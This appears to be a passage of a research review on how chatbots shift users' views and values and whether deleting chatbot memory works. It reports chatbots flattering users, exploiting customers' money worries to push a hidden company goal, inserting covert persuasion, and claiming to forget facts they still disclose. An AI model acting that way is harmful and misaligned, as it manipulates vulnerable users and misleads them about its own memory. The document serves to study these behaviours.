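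The researchers wrote the susceptible users to be exploitable, and no real person took part. Companies have since reported results from training on real reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company believes that several changes, including the ratings, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

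In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe training models on the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Its tone became bubblier, and too much of this training produced messages that ended "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, so the training indirectly included a signal of continued use. Neither company describes a model that singled out susceptible users, so the targeting that Williams and colleagues found remains a laboratory result.

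Researchers also disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from people's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human judgements. In each, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on a public voting site and −2.3 points in a project that recruited raters from five countries. A company's choice of raters therefore matters a great deal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to earlier stages, when a model learns from general text and from example answers. Ratings could still amplify an existing tendency, as OpenAI believes they did.

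A business can also get a model to exploit vulnerable people simply by giving it a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

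Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the hidden goal and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Across the nine open models, the goal raised the use of this tactic by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The extra increase was 10.4 points for customers short of money, but there was none for customers with nobody to talk to. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a capable model need not behave this way.

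### Which changes are wrongs to undo?

Teachers and friends change what people want too. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies shape preferences deliberately through, for example, moral education and campaigns against smoking. Someone who came to love Bach because of a good teacher does not need their earlier tastes restored.

One way to identify a wrongful change is to ask what the person would have wanted without the system. Both papers by Carroll and colleagues measure influence against this baseline, which is also the standard for user reversal. It works well for measuring how much a system has changed someone, but poorly for judging whether the change was wrong, because the Bach lover's change would count as wrongful. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a system bound to this baseline could never help people improve on it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that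 systems that tie people to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as the world changes.

Asking whether the person endorses the change on reflection gives the right answer for the Bach lover. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test in their formal account of good influence, which requires that a person not end up wishing things had gone differently. But they judge this by the preferences the person has at the end, which the system may have produced. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad to know what he believes is the truth about the world, so the change in him passes the test. More thorough manipulation would only make his endorsement more sincere. Telling Bob how the system converted him would make his answer more informative, though he might just think he had been lucky.

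Relying on the user's earlier preferences doesn't solve this. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him miserable. The researchers also considered allowing only influence that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. Under that rule the system could do nothing for this man, because his earlier and later selves never agree. The researchers compared eight rules for whose preferences should count, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

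Openness is easier to check, because an investigator can look for a hidden goal without knowing what the user really wants. The airline's chatbot clearly fails this test. But influence that people can see can still harm them, as advertisements harm gamblers, and much harmless influence is never declared, such as picking up a friend's taste in music. Sycophancy is hard to judge by openness, because a company may have no secret plan to disclose, yet its users may not realise that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anyone.

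The remaining criterion is whether the change served the person's interests. This captures what matters most when people lose sleep, money or friends, but somebody has to decide what those interests are, and the system itself is a bad choice. Williams and colleagues trained a model on user feedback and found that its reasoning almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

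Two invented cases show how the criteria can conflict. In one, a health insurer provides Maya's chatbot and secretly instructs it to put her off smoking. After a year she no longer wants cigarettes and is glad of the change. In the other, a companion app tells her that its makers designed it to be good company. After a year she prefers it to her friends, has let those friendships lapse, and says she is happy with that.

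| Criterion | Secret campaign against smoking | Openly engaging companion |
|---|---|---|
| Would she have wanted this without the system? | No | No |
| Does she endorse it on reflection? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the influence open? | No | Yes |
| Did it serve her interests? | Yes | Probably not |

Whether someone wronged Maya is a separate question from whether she would benefit from changing back. The insurer wronged her by deceiving her, but the remedy is to tell her the truth, not to restore her craving. The companion app deceived nobody, yet she may have more reason to undo the change it caused. How open the influence was matters mainly to whether she was wronged, while her interests and her considered view matter to whether she would benefit from changing back.

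Even if everyone agreed on the criteria, Maya would still have to choose the reset using her changed preferences. In the example of the sensational news, her taste is 0.88 when she opens the settings. If she enjoys news less the further it is from her taste, neutral news at 0.5 looks much worse to her than sensational news at 1. It would still look worse for the first three days of the reset, and the system could relearn her old taste until day 20. The further a system has moved someone, the less attractive a reset looks, so a user's refusal is weak evidence that she doesn't need one. Asking her again later may not help. Carroll and colleagues note that someone whose preferences a system has changed may ask to stay that way.

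A user could give the system instructions in advance, before her tastes change. A 2024 paper imagines Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or abandon the earlier instruction in the very situation she meant it for.

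## Do conversations with AI change what people care about, and for how long?

The models in which a system shifts its user's tastes leave open whether those tastes return to what they were once the influence stops. Researchers can now partly answer this for chatbots, because they have followed up with people days, weeks or months after a conversation. Most of the evidence concerns attitudes, such as views on a government policy. Few studies have measured values, and the studies of behaviour mostly cover small acts such as signing a petition.

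### One conversation, ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, to show how much ratings change without persuasion.

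The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, including 56 elite debaters who chose the policies themselves and were paid to research them. Their advantage seems to have come from the volume of text, as the AI averaged 294 words a reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People changed their views more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

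In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked everyone the same questions again, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9. On average, someone who would otherwise have rated a policy at 40 would have rated it at about 53 straight after the conversation and about 42 in the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

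About 14% of the AI's initial effect therefore remained. The 95% range for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that remained could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and about a third of the original participants did not take part. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

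Two measurements can't show whether the rest of the change faded steadily over the ten months or mostly within the first few weeks.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to talk with a persuader, but most people never ask a chatbot to argue with them about policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and ran their experiment on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a file of instructions and preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one could personalise its replies from the start.

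After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,422 of these people to a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against that person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

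| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words in the sentences that named the policy | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

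The hidden argument may have had no effect. The p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, but the 95% range runs from zero to 0.069. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the argument rarely came up. Of the people whose chatbot had the secret instruction, 40% never saw it mention basic income in eight weeks. That figure would have been higher, but after five weeks, when only a third had seen a mention, the researchers added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

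Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to make its arguments. The top third received more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark in an answer about something else seems to influence people much less than a conversation on the subject.

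The researchers made persuasion easier than it would normally be by choosing a policy on which few Americans have firm views and paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But persuasion was also harder because the instruction was deliberately restrained, participants knew they might encounter persuasive content, and neither model had extra training in persuasion. A company willing to push harder could probably persuade people more, but its users would be more likely to notice. Even with this mild version, people became slightly less inclined to keep using the chatbot (by 0.11 standard deviations), although they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

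Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long the effect lasted, but dropped it because the effect was so small. There are hints that it faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had an opening in the previous seven days. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from the rest in other ways.

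A side experiment on the same platform shows the fading more clearly. Before the main study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following five weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero.

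Each of these estimates could be off by about 0.08 in either direction, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The effect on what people believed about the evidence seems to have lasted longer than the effect on their overall views. Eight weeks later, people who had received the one-sided version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That gap was 56% of its original size, compared with about 35% for their overall views.

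In the invented example of Maya's taste for sensational news, her recovery depended on a pull back towards her original taste. The social media experiment and the ten-month follow-up both suggest that attitudes to public issues are also pulled back towards where they started, at least after brief exposure.

### From moral judgements to values

Someone can change her mind about basic income without changing what she cares about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a change in people's values themselves. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed badly and a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler.

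After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgement. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The ratings moved as intended. Those the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and averaged 6.81 among the 47 people who answered again 14 to 16 days later. At that follow-up, after the researchers removed two outliers, the persuasion rounds still differed from the neutral rounds on an index of movement in the intended direction (p = 0.043).

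A result that close to the 0.05 threshold, from so few people, would be weak evidence under any design. This design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to drift anyway. The index doesn't separate the two effects, because it counted a fall from 8 to 7 as movement in the intended direction in a persuasion round but as a negative change in a neutral one.

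The researchers checked for this by splitting the neutral rounds into those with high and low first ratings. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed, so the immediate effect looks real. Two weeks later, the high ratings in the neutral rounds had also fallen, without any persuasion. The researchers infer that the persuasion lasted because the persuaded ratings held steady over those two weeks. But if the persuaded ratings hold steady while the neutral ones move towards them, the difference between the two groups shrinks. A test of persistence needs to compare first and last ratings across these matched groups, which their check doesn't do.

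The title's reference to values also goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers asked participants to judge eight particular acts and later asked about the same eight. If participants' values had changed, their judgements of acts they had never discussed should have changed too. After two weeks, the chatbot had no overall effect on how much punishment people wanted, even for the acts they had discussed.

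*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Respondents completed a standard questionnaire that describes people with different aims in life and asks how similar each is to the respondent, from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtracted each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. The main score, "personal focus", was the weight respondents gave to their own interests, such as independence and achievement, minus the weight they gave to social concerns, such as tradition and the welfare of others.

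Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in part of the questionnaire after each. In one, someone had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the same considerations.

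People who had talked to a model moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, depending on the model (d = 0.37 to 0.51). They mainly gave more weight to personal success, and their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. After the next task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, these differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. With 50 people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a small remaining difference, but most of the shift had clearly gone.

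Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities that are active during a particular decision. The conversations seem to have affected only these active priorities. That can still matter, because many decisions take only a few minutes. If Maya asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city and sends her reply that evening, a shift that fades overnight could still affect her decision. How people rated the chatbots did not predict how far their priorities moved, so users may be poor judges of whether a conversation has changed their priorities.

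Some of the shift may have come from extra thinking time, because talking to a model took several minutes longer than reading the summary. The dilemmas were also about strangers, and people may respond differently when a dilemma involves their own partner or job.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) found that some changes do last. Intellectual humility means recognising that your beliefs might be wrong and being willing to revise them. It is a habit of mind as much as a value, and psychologists generally regard it as stable. Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation about intellectual humility or an unrelated conversation of similar length. In the humility conversation, a language model explained the idea, asked people to apply it to various situations, and then asked them to come up with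 their own situations while it questioned their reasoning.

The conversation about humility raised people's humility scores by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale than the unrelated conversation did. Fourteen days later, the difference was still 0.19, although the data are also compatible with a loss of up to half the effect. In the group that discussed humility, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error would easily explain, compared with 4.5% in the other group.

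The results also relied on participants' descriptions of themselves. People who have had a lesson on why humility is valuable may describe themselves as humbler without having changed, and the comparison group had no such lesson. Watching how participants behaved in an argument would have been a better test. If the change is real, though, few people would want to undo it, because the conversation dealt openly with humility, and earlier research links the trait to more accurate judgement and less susceptibility to conspiracy beliefs. So a lasting change is not in itself evidence of harm.

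The contrast with Rahman and colleagues' result may come from what people did in the conversations. Their participants never discussed values, whereas Mahjabin and Baten's spent the whole time learning about one disposition and connecting it to their own lives. The effects of such practice could plausibly last longer than a passing change of emphasis, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

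### What people do

Questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

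There was no clear link between how much a conversation increased support for a petition and how many extra signatures it won. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the conversation, combining different models and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. If people signed because the AI had changed their minds, the versions that most increased support should also have won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. In the second, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but won the fewest extra signatures.

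The correlation compares versions of a conversation rather than individuals, so people whose opinions shifted may still have been more likely to sign. It is also imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. By a standard approximation, the true value could be between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first experiment and between about −0.6 and 0.8 in the second.

A further analysis suggests why the two effects might differ. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and won signatures mainly from people who did. It got the second group to act on a concern they already had. Similarly, a chatbot could get Maya to stop seeing Tom by encouraging an irritation she already felt, without changing how much she values friendship. She might then answer a values questionnaire the same way she did a year ago, even though her life had changed a good deal.

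The petition experiments measured behaviour immediately after the conversation. The researchers who ran the ten-month follow-up also measured later behaviour. In their fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither the AI conversations nor those with fundraisers had a detectable effect.

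These decisions required little sacrifice, and nobody has shown that a short conversation can similarly influence decisions that require more. But an act can have lasting results even when the urge behind it fades, as with the first donation, which the charity kept.

### Slow change in ordinary use

How much this matters depends partly on how often people have such conversations outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of them, and people asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly accounted for 5.75%, so a chatbot that discussed politics only when the conversation naturally led there would often go a long time without doing so.

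Personal matters are different because the user often raises them. Maya brings up Tom most evenings, so a chatbot that takes her side doesn't need an excuse to mention him. People may also let a chatbot do their thinking even when it isn't arguing for anything. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2026) for the concern that people can lose some of their agency when a chatbot takes the mental effort out of a task.

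Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that tests of single conversations miss changes that build up across many. For example, a steady increase in mentions of low mood over months could be a warning, even though a single mention may mean little. They call for long-term records of people's conversations, linked to measures of how those people change.

Small effects can build up even if each one fades. Suppose that a chatbot shifts someone's view by the same amount, e, every week, and that a share s of any existing shift survives to the next week. The total then approaches:

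e + es + es² + … = e ÷ (1 − s)

In the social media experiment, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the effect faded at a constant rate, s would be about 0.84, and the total would level off at just over six times the weekly shift. If nothing faded, the total would keep growing.

This calculation assumes that the tenth repetition of an argument works as well as the first, which is doubtful. In the basic income experiment, seven weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but the dose was so small that growth would have been hard to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

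*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few datasets on repeated conversations with AI. It contains the conversations of 770 Italian adults, who each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about maths, and health misinformation. After each conversation, participants estimated how much it had changed their opinion. This is a weaker measure than comparing their opinions before and after, since people can misjudge how much their opinions have changed. All participants talked to an AI, so the data can't show how their views would have developed otherwise. The dataset also leaves out most of the 2,644 people who registered, many of whom did not complete all four conversations.

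None of these studies measures how one person's priorities change over years with the same assistant. The hidden argument lasted eight weeks, and the ten-month follow-up was of people who had had only brief contact with the persuaders. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people keener on AI companionship, but they measured this preference straight after the final conversation.

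Averages could also hide such a change. Most of these experiments looked for movement in a direction the researchers had chosen. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might make solitary users more solitary and sociable users more sociable, leaving the average the same. To detect this, researchers would have to measure each person's values before they started using the chatbot, keep measuring them for several years, and include a comparison group with little or no chatbot use. Few people who already talk to a chatbot every day have a record of their values from before they began.

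## Does clearing a chatbot's memory make it forget the user?

Researchers have found that deleting all of a user's data usually reduces what commercial chatbots can recall about her, but doesn't always remove everything. Asking a chatbot in conversation to forget something works much less well. Researchers can test whether a chatbot has forgotten a user by deleting her data and then asking the chatbot about it, which is much easier than testing whether she has changed back.

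### One fact, several copies

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of an eight-message conversation in which a user tells a chatbot in message 1 that she lives in Paris. The model confirms this in message 2 and draws on it in messages 4 and 8, which are about other things. If the user deletes messages 1 and 2, a reader can still work out where she lives from messages 4 and 8.

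The fact can even affect the model's replies after the original message has dropped out of its input. Ohrimenko gives the example of a model that receives only the five most recent messages. When it writes message 8, its input no longer includes message 1. But the input does include message 4, which contains information about the location because the model wrote it while message 1 was still in the input.

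Ohrimenko therefore argues that deleting a message should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in view, every reply it wrote with those replies in view, and so on. If message 1 was in view when the model wrote messages 2, 4 and 8 but not message 6, then messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 should be deleted and the rest can stay. The same rule applies to summaries. A summary of Maya's month draws on all her chats, so removing one fact properly means rewriting the summary without it.

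Commercial products don't work this way. When Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact came up again in the next exchange. Ohrimenko also removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked the chatbot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then referred to it again, because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, deleting individual prompts left other replies that revealed the information. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails. Ohrimenko reported the results to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

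Ohrimenko also built a prototype that records which messages the model saw when it wrote each reply, and tested it on 100 invented people. After a request to remove a fact, an ordinary model with memory still answered questions about that fact correctly at least 96% of the time. With the prototype, the figure was 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% for a model with no memory. The prototype also kept the facts that nobody had asked to delete.

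Searching for messages that resemble the deleted fact worked less well. In a test on 20 of the invented people, a search broad enough to match the prototype at removing the fact also removed so much else that the model could answer only about 26% of questions about the facts it should have kept. The prototype can also miss messages, because it tracks only what the model writes. If the user later mentions running beside the Seine, that message stays unless it matches the deletion request.

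Clearing the chat history does not delete copies of the conversation held elsewhere. If a company has trained a model on the conversation, some trace may remain in the model's weights. According to draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, erasing such data may require retraining or deleting the model. Editing the weights directly is cheaper, but Ohrimenko cites research in which the data could sometimes still be extracted afterwards.

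Outside companies may also hold copies, which clearing the chatbot's memory does not delete. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) identifies 13 chatbot platforms, including ChatGPT, Character.AI and Grok, that pass prompts or conversation titles to third-party trackers. Eight of the 13, not including those three, send a single company both this data and the user's registration email address, which lets it link the conversation to a real person.

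### What five products could still recall

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion more systematically in the FORGETMENOT audit. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, such as medical conditions, income and family events. They chose unusual details so that a chatbot that named one had probably stored it rather than guessed it. The invented users revealed these details during ordinary tasks, such as getting help with an email, and never asked the chatbot to remember anything. The researchers ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, using free accounts on five products.

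The researchers first deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They then looked at the memory list in each product's settings, asked the chatbot what it remembered about the user, and asked about each detail separately. The table gives the share of the 83 details that each method revealed.

| Product | Memory list in settings | "What do you remember about me?" | A question about each detail |
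|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | None | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | None | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

Only Claude's list contained as many details as the chatbot gave in answer to the separate questions. ChatGPT's list left out nearly half of what the chatbot could recall, while Copilot and Gemini listed nothing but could still supply about a third of the details. A user can't choose to delete a detail she doesn't know the product has. Asking for an overview doesn't solve this, since ChatGPT and Claude mentioned fewer details in reply than their lists contained.

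Next, the researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. This table gives the share of replies that correctly disclosed each detail. These figures are lower than those above because the first table counted a detail if it appeared even once.

| Product | Direct questions, chats deleted | Direct questions, chats and memory deleted | Indirect prompts, chats and memory deleted |
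|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

(The first figure for Replika is worked out from the published average for all five products.)

After complete deletion, Claude and Gemini disclosed almost nothing about the users, Replika disclosed half as much as before, and Copilot disclosed nearly as much as before. ChatGPT still disclosed that one invented user had ulcerative colitis and described how that person had come out to their family, details too specific to be lucky guesses.

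The differences between products are less certain than they appear in the table. In the researchers' second group of accounts, where the conversations took a different form, Copilot's rate after complete deletion was only 1.9%, while Gemini's was 7.9%. With just two invented people, a few details can change a product's ranking.

Gemini's results are also puzzling, because its rate fell from 10.3% to zero even though its option to delete all memories was missing and the researchers could only repeat the steps for deleting chats. The 48-hour wait or a change to the product might explain the fall. Products did change during the audit, and Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features before the researchers could include them.

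The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show where the surviving details were stored. Some might have disappeared if the researchers had waited longer than two days. Jarin and colleagues report no response from the companies.

### Having no record and declining to answer

When the researchers asked Copilot for one invented user's date of birth, it denied having the date but supplied it in reply to a different prompt. When a chatbot says it doesn't remember a fact, the user can't tell whether it has no record of the fact or has one and isn't disclosing it, unless another prompt reveals it.

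*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) compares telling a model to forget something with editing its memory. Ramesh modified Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, so that its memory of each exchange could be located and excluded. In one test conversation, a user mentions a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updates it to $400,000. The model still answers $400,000 when it is only told to forget the update, but when the update is removed from its memory, it answers $350,000, as it does when it has never processed the update.

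Ramesh repeated the comparison on 96 long conversations, built from 32 deletion requests. The model disclosed the deleted answer in 54 conversations when told to forget it, in 15 after its memory was edited, and in 13 when it had never stored the exchange. Those 13 disclosures occurred because a model can sometimes guess an answer or infer it from the rest of the conversation.

Repeated questioning widened the gap. In a separate test, Ramesh asked 18 questions about fictional authors and sampled 200 replies to each. The model that had been told to forget answered all 18 correctly at least once. The edited model did so for only three, the same three that a model without the record could guess.

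Even the edited memory contained a trace of the deleted record. Ramesh built a statistical test that uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers to distinguish an edited memory from one that never held the record. Given one of each, the test would pick correctly about 67% of the time for a typical record, compared with 50% by guessing. The trace remains because the model processed later parts of the conversation while the deleted exchange was still present. Exploiting it requires knowing what to look for and having access to the model's probabilities, so it matters less to most users than the chatbot revealing deleted information in its answers. The editing method is also far from ready for use, since the model answered fewer than half of the questions about retained information correctly, with or without the edit.

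*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when users ask a chatbot in ordinary language to forget something. The researchers wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 such requests and ran them through six add-on memory systems and a model that reread the whole conversation. They also ran a copy of each conversation without the requests, so that they would not credit a system with forgetting a fact it had never stored.

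A system passed a request only if it had stored the information, no longer disclosed it under any of several kinds of questioning, still knew unrelated facts and could learn new ones. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request. But even on the easier test of no longer giving the fact when asked, the best system scored 53.6% and most scored below 20%.

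Asking a system to forget something often left the stored record unchanged. One system saved "please forget this" as another message. Another compressed each part of a conversation into notes and never edited them afterwards. When users gave a new fact to replace an old one, the two stronger models usually answered with the new one, but the old one remained and further questioning could reveal it.

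Other systems forgot too much. One lost a user's street address that nobody had asked it to delete. The model that reread everything sometimes replied "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts. Anyone who asked only about the deleted fact would mistake that reply for successful forgetting.

Xie and colleagues tested how research systems handled requests made in invented conversations. They did not test commercial products or delete buttons. Their results still give users a good reason to use the settings menu. Anyone who asks a chatbot to forget something, as Meta AI allows, should check the saved details afterwards.

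### How long a cleared profile stays clear

Even if a deletion works perfectly, the chatbot starts learning about the user again from her next message, and she will tell it much of this outright. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. On average, 52% of the messages with personal information came in the first half of a person's history, so people revealed such information almost as often in the second half.

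A model can also infer things that users don't state. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, guess the country, gender and age of 1,057 users from larger and larger portions of the remaining messages. When the model settled on the correct country or gender, it typically needed the first 5% of the messages, the smallest portion tested. For age, it typically needed 70%.

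Five percent of an average-length history is roughly 40 to 60 messages, which Maya could send within a few evenings. Some of these inferences are easy. For example, writing in Portuguese is an obvious clue that someone is one of the Brazilian users.

These medians exclude users the model never got right. Even with whole histories, it correctly identified the gender of only half of the women and the nationality of 53% of the Pakistani users, and it did not correctly identify the age of anyone 45 or over. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was male, Western or young. After a user clears their profile, the chatbot can therefore quickly build a new one that contains mistakes as well as facts.

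Personality seems harder to infer than country. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews with 555 people about their recent experiences, comparing the models' personality assessments with the people's own questionnaire answers. It concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality. Those models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

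Once a chatbot has a few facts or guesses about a user, its own replies can help it collect more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users who each talked to an assistant 80 times. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts at work. In a later session, the assistant replies as if the user does shift work, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the assistant saves both.

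With memory on, 38% of the assistant's replies referred to something personal from an earlier session. Simulated users stated or confirmed a personal fact in 18.5% of their messages after the opening one, compared with 12.1% without memory. The researchers also removed all mentions of certain facts from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. This reduced later disclosures about twice as much as expected from its effect on the user's next message, which suggests that each mention leads to further ones.

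Wrong guesses can become permanent in the same way. If the assistant assumes something false and the user doesn't correct it, it may save the assumption and repeat it later. Correcting it reveals the truth, and refusing to discuss the subject can also give information away. In one version of the simulation, users without health insurance were more likely to avoid the subject, and after a refusal the model became more likely to predict that the user was uninsured.

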